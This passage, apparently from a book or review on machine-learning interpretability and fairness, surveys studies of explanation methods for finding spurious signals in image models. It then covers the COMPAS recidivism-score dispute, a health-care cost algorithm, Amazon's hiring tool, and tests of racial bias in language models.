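Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would help an engineer who doesn't know what is wrong with a flawed model. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty. To check whether a network had learned this signal, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had the signal in training, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class.

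They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Heat maps, made by four methods based on gradients.
- Concept activation, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names. The user collects images that show the concept, such as a hospital tag, and images that do not. A linear classifier learns to separate their representations, which gives a direction for the concept, much like the gender direction in word vectors. The method then measures whether moving a representation along that direction raises the score of the class.
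- Training-example ranking, which estimates which training images most affected the prediction for a given image.

The researchers defined three measures, each based on how similar two explanations are. For heat maps, the similarity is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The researchers treated values above 0.75 as high and values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. The table gives the range across the four heat-map methods in the bone-age task.

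| Measure | Explanations compared | Good value | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Spurious model on an image with the signal; an ideal map that marks only the signal | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Spurious and normal models, on an image without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Spurious and normal models, on an image with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

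Heat maps highlighted the tag fairly well in images that contained it, but they failed to highlight the blur. They also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag for normal models that ignored it. In the cause-for-concern results, three of the four methods had values below 0.4 on the tag, so the two models' maps did differ. But an engineer with only one model has no normal model to compare it with, and a map of an image without the tag cannot highlight the tag.

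Concept activation detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, with no false positives, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, such as parts of the hand, the spurious and normal models looked alike. Training-example ranking had a similar weakness, since a user had to choose an image with a tag and notice that the top-ranked training images had tags too.

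The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median rating, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
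|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led people who did not know about the signals to clearly reject the spurious model. Explanations lowered its rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, but training examples lowered the normal model's rating by the same amount. Among people who had been warned about the signals, only concept activation brought the spurious model's rating below the middle, and only for visible signals.

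Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reached a similar conclusion from tests with users. Heat maps were enough to spot biases in simple settings but not in complex ones. This may be because they show where the important pixels are without showing what the model recognises there. For example, a heat map that covers a bird's wing could mean that the colour, the shape or the sharpness of the image mattered.

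### What a trained classifier can find in an explanation

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute this pessimism, first by criticising the measures. A fake explanation method that produced only random noise scored 0.965 on known signal detection, close to the 1.000 of an ideal method. The test used very simple pictures, but it shows that similarity scores like this one need a baseline to be interpretable.

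Their own measure uses a classifier instead of a human reader. For each artefact (a small square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind to tell spurious networks from normal ones, and tested it on the other 30 of each. Its test accuracy is the explainer divergence score, and guessing would give 0.5.

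On one set of images, heat maps scored between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three artefacts. They scored about as well on pictures that neither contained the artefact nor belonged to the class linked with it, although people could see nothing unusual in those maps. On the other set, heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and training-example rankings did better, between 0.80 and 0.89. Concept-based explanations usually scored lowest but still averaged above 0.5.

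Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a person who does not know about a flaw can notice it, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain any trace of it that a program could use. Their program had already seen explanations from 140 networks, each correctly labelled as having the same flaw or none. A hospital with one pneumonia model has no such collection, and if it knew enough to build one, it would already suspect the flaw. The results are therefore compatible, and they suggest that the main difficulty is recognising the trace of a flaw in the explanations. It is harder to say whether a program trained on some flaws could recognise a different one in a realistic network.

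### Race in medical images

Sometimes people cannot identify the clue a model uses, even with the help of explanations. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists cannot predict race from the same images.

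The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body-mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the distribution of diseases and breast density each reached 0.61. Heat maps showed no single anatomical region that explained the result. Networks could still predict race from separate parts of the images, and from images filtered so heavily that experts could no longer make out the anatomy.

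These networks were trained to predict race. Their success shows that any network trained to find pneumonia could use race as a proxy, but not that it does. A hospital worried that a diagnostic model treats groups differently can compare the model's errors between groups. Heat maps would be a poor substitute, because nobody knows what race looks like in an X-ray. Cropping the image would not reliably remove the information, since it is spread over the whole picture.

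### Proposing biases without labels

Newer methods try to give people a short list of suspicious patterns, so that nobody has to name the bias in advance. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) looked for unusual groups among a model's explanations and its internal units. They tested this on skin photographs, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some of the flaws were already in the data. For example, plasters often appear beside harmless skin lesions, so a model can learn that a plaster means no cancer. The researchers added other flaws themselves, such as a microscope-like black circle.

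Together, the methods found every flaw considered, but no single method found them all. Grouping the heat maps exposed the black circle, which is always in the same place, but spread images with rulers, which doctors lay beside lesions, across different groups. Grouping the classifier's internal numbers put those images together. A very common artefact may not look unusual. Experts also have to judge each group, because an unusual strategy can be medically sound.

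Removing a flaw was harder than finding it. With one correction method, the skin model's accuracy was 0.87 on clean images but only 0.60 on images with the black circle added. Corrections can also damage useful knowledge that the model stores together with the flaw. Pahde and colleagues warn that colour patterns that help identify cancer may be mixed up with natural variation in skin tone.

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) use the model's own mistakes. Their main test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which researchers pasted birds onto land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of training images but only half of test images. Overall accuracy can be high even when the model fails on waterbirds pasted onto land, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst.

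The method first breaks the network's internal numbers for small image patches into about ten recurring components, which it calls concepts. A person can look at the patches that activate each one most. For each misclassified image, it then calculates a change to the internal numbers a that would reduce the error L:

a′ = a − d × ∇L

∇L is the gradient of the error and d is the step size. When the network mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the bird is already in the picture, so the correction tends to add "sea". When it mistakes a landbird on water for a waterbird, the correction tends to remove "sea". A concept's score averages how consistently the corrections add it in the first kind of mistake and remove it in the second. The method needs each image's correct class but no background labels.

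Vitry and colleagues then removed the concepts that scored above 0.55 and, as a check, removed the same number at random. They also ran tests on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is strongly linked with gender. The task is to recognise blond hair.

| Data and edit | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no edit | 82.1% | 45.9% |
| Waterbirds, flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% |
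| Waterbirds, random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, no edit | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| CelebA, flagged concepts removed | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| CelebA, random concepts removed | 94.1% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is solid, but the CelebA one is less certain because the results of random removal varied widely. The concepts flagged in CelebA were mostly about hair shape and length and were only weakly linked to the gender labels. The method may have found a clue the labels don't record, or it may have been unable to capture gender, which is spread over the whole face.

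With a worst-group accuracy of 63.8%, the problem is also far from fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023), in *Last layer re-training is sufficient for robustness to spurious correlations*, reached about 93% on Waterbirds with a larger network by retraining its last layer on images balanced between backgrounds. This required someone to know that the background mattered and label it. The method of Vitry and colleagues is for cases where nobody knows this, but it needs a set of images on which the model makes enough mistakes. If every waterbird in the test set is on water, the mistakes that reveal the bias will be rare.

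### Models that must name what they see

Concept bottleneck models build the readable part into the classifier. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a network to predict concepts that people had chosen, such as the wing colour of a bird, and a second model to predict the answer from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the image, g(x) is the list of concept scores, and f turns the list into an answer. If f is a weighted sum, a person can read from the weights how much each concept counts. A user can also correct a concept score. For example, a doctor who sees that the model has missed a bone spur in a knee X-ray can enter it and get a new prediction.

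Concept bottleneck models were about as accurate as an ordinary network at grading knee arthritis. When they identified 200 bird species from 112 concepts, the best of them was wrong on 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. The larger drawback is that people have to choose the concepts in advance and label them on the training images. Concept activation needs only a few hundred example images and works on a model that has already been trained.

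Koh and colleagues also tested misleading backgrounds by giving each bird species its own kind of background in training and changing the pairing in the test. The ordinary network misidentified more than 60% of the birds and the bottleneck models about half. Leaving the background off the list of concepts therefore helped but did not solve the problem, because the first network still receives the whole picture and can use the background to predict the wing colour.

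The concept scores can also carry information that their names do not suggest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei et al., 2021) describes a model trained to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using only two concepts, whether the digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. Neither score should have helped with other digits, yet the model did clearly better than chance on them, because small differences in the scores still depended on the digit's shape. Similarly, a score labelled "bone spur" could vary slightly with the hospital's tag, and someone who read only the concept names and weights would not see it.

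## Risk scores for defendants and for patients

Image classifiers work from pixels, but many of the scores that courts and hospitals use come from tables with named columns, such as age, number of arrests or last year's medical bills. Two such scores are among the best-known cases of alleged racial bias in software. US courts use one, COMPAS, to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. US health systems used the other to find patients who need extra care. In both cases, outsiders found the racial disparity by comparing the scores with what happened to people, without reading a formula.

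### ProPublica's error rates

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. Its maker, Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, keeps the formula secret. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the scores in Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, its reporters obtained the scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and matched them to later criminal records. They flagged scores of 5 or more because COMPAS labels these medium or high risk. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters.

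| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among people with no new arrest | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share not flagged, among people with a new arrest | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share with a new arrest, among people flagged | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged. Northpointe replied that a score is fair if its flags are correct equally often in both groups. COMPAS does well by that standard, since its flags were correct for 63% of the Black defendants it flagged and 59% of the white defendants.

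*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had assembled their data, which had raised the overall share of people with a new arrest from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the error rates in the middle two rows, which were the basis of the accusation, but the shares of correct flags in the last row are too high.

### Why the two kinds of fairness conflict

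Both sides had their figures roughly right. An invented example shows how a score can pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| People flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders among those flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 40% | 40% |
| Share of harmless people flagged | 20 of 50, or 40% | 8 of 80, or 10% |

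The tool is equally reliable in both groups when it flags someone, and it misses the same share of reoffenders. Yet a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to get a flag as a harmless person in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are correct, FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of harmless people it flags. Then

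FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

In group A, the tool catches 60% of the 50 reoffenders, which is 30 people. If 60% of its flags are correct, those 30 correct flags come with 20 false ones. The false flags fall on the 50 people who do not reoffend, so 40% of them are wrongly flagged. In group B, 12 correct flags come with 8 false ones, which fall on 80 people who do not reoffend, so 10% of them are wrongly flagged.

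If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR. Flagging 32 harmless people in group B instead of 8 would equalise the false flags in the example, but then only 12 of that group's 44 flags would be correct. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) lists the exceptions: the groups reoffend at equal rates, or the tool never flags a harmless person.

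According to the formula, most of the gap in Broward County comes from the different rates of arrest. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for Black ones, it would have flagged about 27% of the white defendants who had no new arrest, given their group's new-arrest rate of 39%, compared with 45% for Black defendants. Most of the gap would therefore remain in a score that treated both groups identically by Northpointe's standard. Raising the cut-off doesn't help either, since the ratio between the two groups' rates grew from two to three when ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as flags.

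Which measure matters depends partly on who is asking. A judge looking at a flagged defendant wants to know how often flags are right, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the risk of getting a flag anyway. It also depends on what a flag does. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives flagged people the longest penalty allowed and everyone else the shortest. Among harmless people, the average penalty in the two groups then differs by

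(longest − shortest) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

If a high-risk flag meant 100 extra days in jail, Black defendants in Broward County who did not reoffend would spend about 21 days longer there, on average, than white defendants who did not reoffend. If the flag instead brought help, such as support after release, the same imbalance would benefit the Black defendants. Chouldechova concludes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that no statistic can settle what is fair.

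### A new arrest is not the same as a new crime

All these figures count arrests, so a person who commits a crime and is never caught appears in the table as harmless. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) reviews extensive evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest, especially for drug and traffic offences, where the police choose whom to look for. Some researchers regard arrests for violent crime as a much less biased measure, but the paper shows that the chance of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the offender's race.

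Suppose that 40 of every 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and that the police arrest 30 of those 40 in one group and 20 in the other. The records will show reoffending rates of 30% and 20%. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will rate the first group as riskier, and it will pass Northpointe's test, because that test uses the same records. ProPublica's test uses them too, so both sides of the argument about error rates assumed that arrests were a sound measure of reoffending.

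### Guessing at a secret formula

ProPublica also reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for prior crimes, age, sex and later arrests. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that this is not evidence that COMPAS uses race, because ProPublica adjusted for age incorrectly.

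Rudin and colleagues tried to reconstruct part of the COMPAS formula. Northpointe's user guide gives an equation in which the score falls linearly with age. If that is right, the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record, should also fall linearly. In the Broward data it followed a curve, falling by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, 0.032 a year up to 50, and 0.021 a year after that. Black defendants in the data tend to be younger, so an analysis that misjudges the effect of age can wrongly attribute part of it to race. After subtracting their estimate of the age curve, Rudin and colleagues found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

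Rudin and colleagues criticize ProPublica's analysis as linear in age, although the published table sorts defendants into three age bands. Bands cannot follow a curve closely either, so the criticism may still hold. They acknowledge that their reconstruction rests on assumptions only Northpointe could check. Northpointe replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered: "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!"

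The number of inputs to COMPAS was also in dispute. Its questionnaire has 137 items, and Rudin calculates that if staff mistype 1% of the answers, more than half of questionnaires will contain a mistake. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that most of these items assess a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the score for violent crime uses at most 26 of them. At the same 1% error rate, about 23% of defendants would still have an error in that score.

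COMPAS is a black box only because its formula is a trade secret. According to Rudin, people could read the model if Northpointe released it, because it appears to add up a few subscales and two terms for age. Publishing the formula would have quickly settled the questions about race, age and the number of inputs.

### Rudin's case for replacing black boxes

Rudin concludes that courts should stop trying to explain models like COMPAS and use readable ones instead. The argument is based partly on Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, with ProPublica's analysis as the main example, and partly on what judges and defendants need.

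A judge has to combine the score with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS, for example, does not consider the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who cannot see how many points a defendant got for age or past arrests cannot tell how much to adjust the score for a drug treatment programme or an unusually brutal crime. Defendants are even worse off. In the 2016 Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, reasoning that the score was only advisory, but required reports to warn that the company does not disclose how the score weighs each factor. Rudin and colleagues regard the chance to check one's own score as a form of fairness, regardless of the error rates.

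Rudin also points out that the company earns money from the score but faces no consequences when a mistake keeps someone in prison. One proposed rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would make sellers of black boxes report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

### Three rules that match COMPAS

The argument would be weak if readable models predicted arrests less accurately. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, tested this on ProPublica's data with CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules. It produced the following:

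- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.005, the value used here, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the cases to be worth including. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best result that each unfinished list could still reach. If even that result is worse than the best complete list's so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and every list that begins with it. When no lists are left to try, it has proved that no list of this kind does better on the training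 data.

On held-out defendants the rules were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. The difference is much smaller than the variation between test samples, which was nearly two points. Logistic regression, random forests and six other methods did no better. All of them are only modestly useful, since predicting "no arrest" for everyone would be right about 55% of the time in ProPublica's data.

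The rules also reproduce COMPAS's racial gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, they flag a far larger share of Black defendants than white defendants, and among those who are arrested again, they miss a larger share of white defendants. A reader can see where the gap comes from, because the rules use only age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, against 2.6 for white defendants. Rudin and colleagues found that a model using age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Making the rules readable did not reduce the gap, but unlike COMPAS's hidden formula, they let a court debate how much youth and past arrests should count.

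The rules can also make the same mistakes about individuals. ProPublica compared two people arrested for petty theft. COMPAS gave a score of 3 to a man with two armed robberies and an attempted armed robbery on his record, and he went on to commit a grand theft. It gave a score of 8 to a young woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and she did not reoffend. If juvenile offences count, the third rule flags the woman, while no rule flags a man over 23 with three prior offences. But anyone who reads the rules can see that they fail here because they count offences regardless of how serious they were, and a judge can allow for that.

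### Objections to the argument

Readable models do sometimes lose accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which combinations of many models beat single decision trees and rule lists by a limited margin. *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network that uses a sparse autoencoder to make its internal features readable, beat the standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested, which suggests that better readable designs can close the gap. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), a large pretrained model for tables makes each prediction as a weighted average of past answers, and users can inspect the weights. Across 55 datasets it came within 0.2% of the opaque version, though it shows users only the past cases behind a prediction, which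 is less than a rule would give them. For predicting arrests, complicated methods gained nothing over three rules, so lost accuracy is a weak objection to readable models there.

Companies have a stronger interest in secrecy. If anyone could copy a formula, a firm that spent years developing it might never recover the cost, and fewer firms would try. Rudin replies that governments could pay a lump sum for a public model, and that academics have already built accurate ones for free. Northpointe said that every agency using its tools had full access to the variables and the logic, but this does not help a defendant who wants to check a score. By 2020, however, the company was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would protect its income without hiding the formula.

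The most serious objection is that the rule list was trained to predict arrests, using the same records as other models. If the police arrest one group more readily, that difference will affect both the list's predictions and its counts of prior offences. Readers can't see this in the list, where "more than three prior offences" looks like a fact about the defendant even though it partly reflects how the police behave. Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions would be a better measure than arrests, but they did not have complete records of them. They do not recommend using the three rules in court, and Angelino and colleagues warn that such models are unsuitable for making policy because they do not describe causes. Rudin and colleagues still prefer risk scores to judges deciding without data, whom they consider more biased and less consistent, and whose reasoning nobody can inspect either.

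### A score for health needs that predicted cost

Researchers could show that the problem with the health score was its target. Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give the sickest extra nurses and appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the most widely used at a large academic hospital, with records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

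The software did not use race. It predicted the cost of a patient's care in the following year from insurance records such as age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. Black and white patients with similar scores had similar costs that year. In the top 5% of scores, care cost $35,541 on average for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The software would have passed the kind of check Northpointe proposed for COMPAS.

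The researchers then compared the scores with medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. They generated about $1,800 less in costs each year than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimates their illness. Their costs may be lower because poverty can make it harder to get to a doctor, and because they may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them.

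To test this explanation, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models with the same inputs and method, changing only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model rated highest.

| Target of the model | Share who are Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
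| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The patients selected this way had more illness and lower spending, so the new target better suits a programme for sick patients.

Accounts of the study often cite a larger figure from the same paper, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, but it comes from a simulation, not from a retrained model. The simulation started with the original software's selection and replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the patients at the threshold were equally ill.

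Doctors corrected only a little of the disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the finding concerns one algorithm at one medical centre. The exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the manufacturer confirmed the pattern when it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the company and the researchers tried a target that combined health with cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In 2019 they were planning to build such improvements into a later version.

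### What the formula would have shown

Suppose the software had been a short, public formula. This one is invented:

predicted cost = $2,000 + $1,500 × number of chronic conditions + 0.4 × last year's cost

A patient with four conditions who cost $9,000 last year gets a prediction of $11,600. A sicker patient with five conditions, who saw a doctor less often and cost $4,000, gets $11,100 and ranks lower. Every term in the formula looks right, and race is not one of them. The direction of the asthma rule in the pneumonia model surprised doctors, but a specialist who read this formula would find nothing to question, because it describes future costs correctly and the mistake is in using it to measure need.

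Reading a model can sometimes suggest that its target is wrong. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* mentions a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have no medical connection with stroke, but they mark people who visit doctors often and are therefore more likely to get a diagnosis. A doctor who saw that list might ask what the model was really predicting. The same predictors would not look suspicious in a model of cost, because one expects frequent visits to matter there.

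Removing past costs from the inputs would not have reliably fixed the problem either, because diagnoses and prescriptions could serve as proxies for them. The experiment with three targets suggests that changing the target is a better fix, since the result changed while the inputs stayed the same.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the harm because they had the scores, knew that the software predicted cost, and had medical records that measured illness separately. Outsiders rarely have all three. The same audit would work on a neural network, since it did not require a readable formula. So the claim that readable models make harmful patterns easier to detect holds for patterns in how the inputs determine the score, but not for a target that measures the wrong thing, because a model can fit such a target faithfully with every term visible. The bias checklist now includes a question for developers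 about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

An audit like this requires a second record of what the score is supposed to measure. Hospitals have blood tests and diagnoses as well as bills, although patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer tests and diagnoses on record. Courts have no comparable record of crimes that never led to an arrest, and convictions only follow from arrests. If COMPAS were public, a defendant could check the arithmetic and a judge could see how much age counts, but neither could tell how many of the people it rated as dangerous had simply been easier to catch.

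## Hiring tools and language models that screen applicants

Large employers receive more job applications than their recruiters can read, so many use software to score or sort applicants. As with the risk scores for defendants, the people being judged usually cannot see how the software works. In the 2010s Amazon built a scorer that learned which terms in a CV counted for or against an applicant. Recruitment companies now also use large language models, which can read a whole CV and recommend whether to interview the applicant.

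### Amazon's star ratings

In 2014 Amazon began a secret project to build a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Dastin (2018) described it for Reuters in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people who knew about it. The tool had learned from CVs sent to the company over ten years, and Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) notes that most of these came from men. In 2015 Amazon realised that the tool was not rating men and women alike for software and other technical jobs. Goodman, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, reports that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's" and applicants from certain women's colleges.

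A shortage of women in the data would not produce this penalty by itself. If "women's" appeared on 5% of the CVs that led to a job and 5% of the others, the word would not help predict who got a job, however few women had applied. The penalty could arise if Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men. It could also arise if the tool rewarded CVs for resembling those of existing staff, which is closer to Goodman's explanation.

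Amazon edited the tool to treat the terms as neutral. By early 2017 it had given up on the tool because it could not rule out that it would learn other ways to discriminate, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. Other words that often appear on the same CVs, such as "netball", could still act as proxies, as wheezing could for asthma in the pneumonia model. Amazon's staff could name the offending words, knew that the pattern was wrong and could change it, but they could not show that their list was complete.

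Bias may not have been Amazon's only reason for scrapping its recruiting tool. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) reports that the technology was also returning results almost at random.

### Direct questions and indirect ones

A language model has no list of word weights to inspect. Developers train it on a huge amount of text, then on people's ratings of its answers. The second stage teaches it to avoid openly prejudiced statements. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied eight models from 2023 and 2024 that had gone through this second stage.

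GPT-4 did well on the standard tests the researchers used. One includes questions that the given facts cannot answer, such as which of two unemployed people, one Black and one white, had not worked hard enough to keep a job. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

The researchers then adapted the psychologists' association test that Caliskan and colleagues had applied to word vectors. Because companies keep the internals of models like GPT-4 private, the new version uses only the model's answers. The prompt gives two names or group labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and a shuffled list of words, and asks the model to write one of the two labels after each word. The score is

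bias = (share of the first label's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of the second label's words that fit it) − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no bias. In one run, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl", five of them in the humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in science or engineering. The score for that run is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another run, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1. Averaged over the eight models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed a bias.

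Bai and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to make decisions, including about hiring. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommended one for a job as a secretary and the other for a job as an executive. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretary job. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers for bias, it mostly found none.

These tests force the model to split two options between two people. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, much of the bias disappeared. For example, GPT-4 agreed almost equally that female students should study science (91%) and humanities (100%). A recruiter who asks a model to pick between two candidates may therefore get more biased answers than one who asks about each candidate separately.

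In GPT-4, each one-unit increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68. This link is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt and could see its own word choices when deciding. Bai and colleagues also acknowledge that the decision tasks closely resembled the association test. Abdullah X's 2026 test with Chilean surnames, where the two tasks were less alike, found almost no carry-over from associations to decisions.

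### Judging people by their dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models for racial bias without naming any group. The study gave the models short texts in African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, and in standard American English. A typical pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". The researchers put each text into a prompt of the form "a person who says [text] tends to be" and measured the probability the model gave to each adjective in a list as the next word. The prompts were otherwise the same, so any difference in the probabilities had to come from the texts.

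They used 2,019 tweets with translations into standard English. For a more realistic comparison, they also used 2,000 unrelated tweets in each dialect. They tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which were also among the five that Americans chose most often for Black people in surveys in 1933 and 1951.

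The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They linked the dialect least with occupations such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with occupations such as cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they gave a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. A general bias against other dialects, such as Appalachian English, or against texts with errors did not explain the results.

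The researchers compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, whose training also included human feedback. The table gives the average favourability of the adjectives each model chose, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| How the model learned about the person | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt named African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| The text was in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback seems to have improved what the model wrote about Black people when the prompt named them, but the small change for dialect could be chance. Hofmann and colleagues argue that the people who rate answers recognize open racism, but that common training sets do not teach a model to treat dialects equally.

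The experiment suggests that race could still affect the outcome of an application after names are removed, for example if a screening tool reads applicants' social media posts. It does not measure discrimination in hiring, because no employer bases a decision on one tweet.

### Identical CVs in a realistic setting

Economists have long tested employers by sending them matched applications that differ only in the name. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that typically white names got about 50% more replies than typically Black ones. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found that the reply rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for white names.

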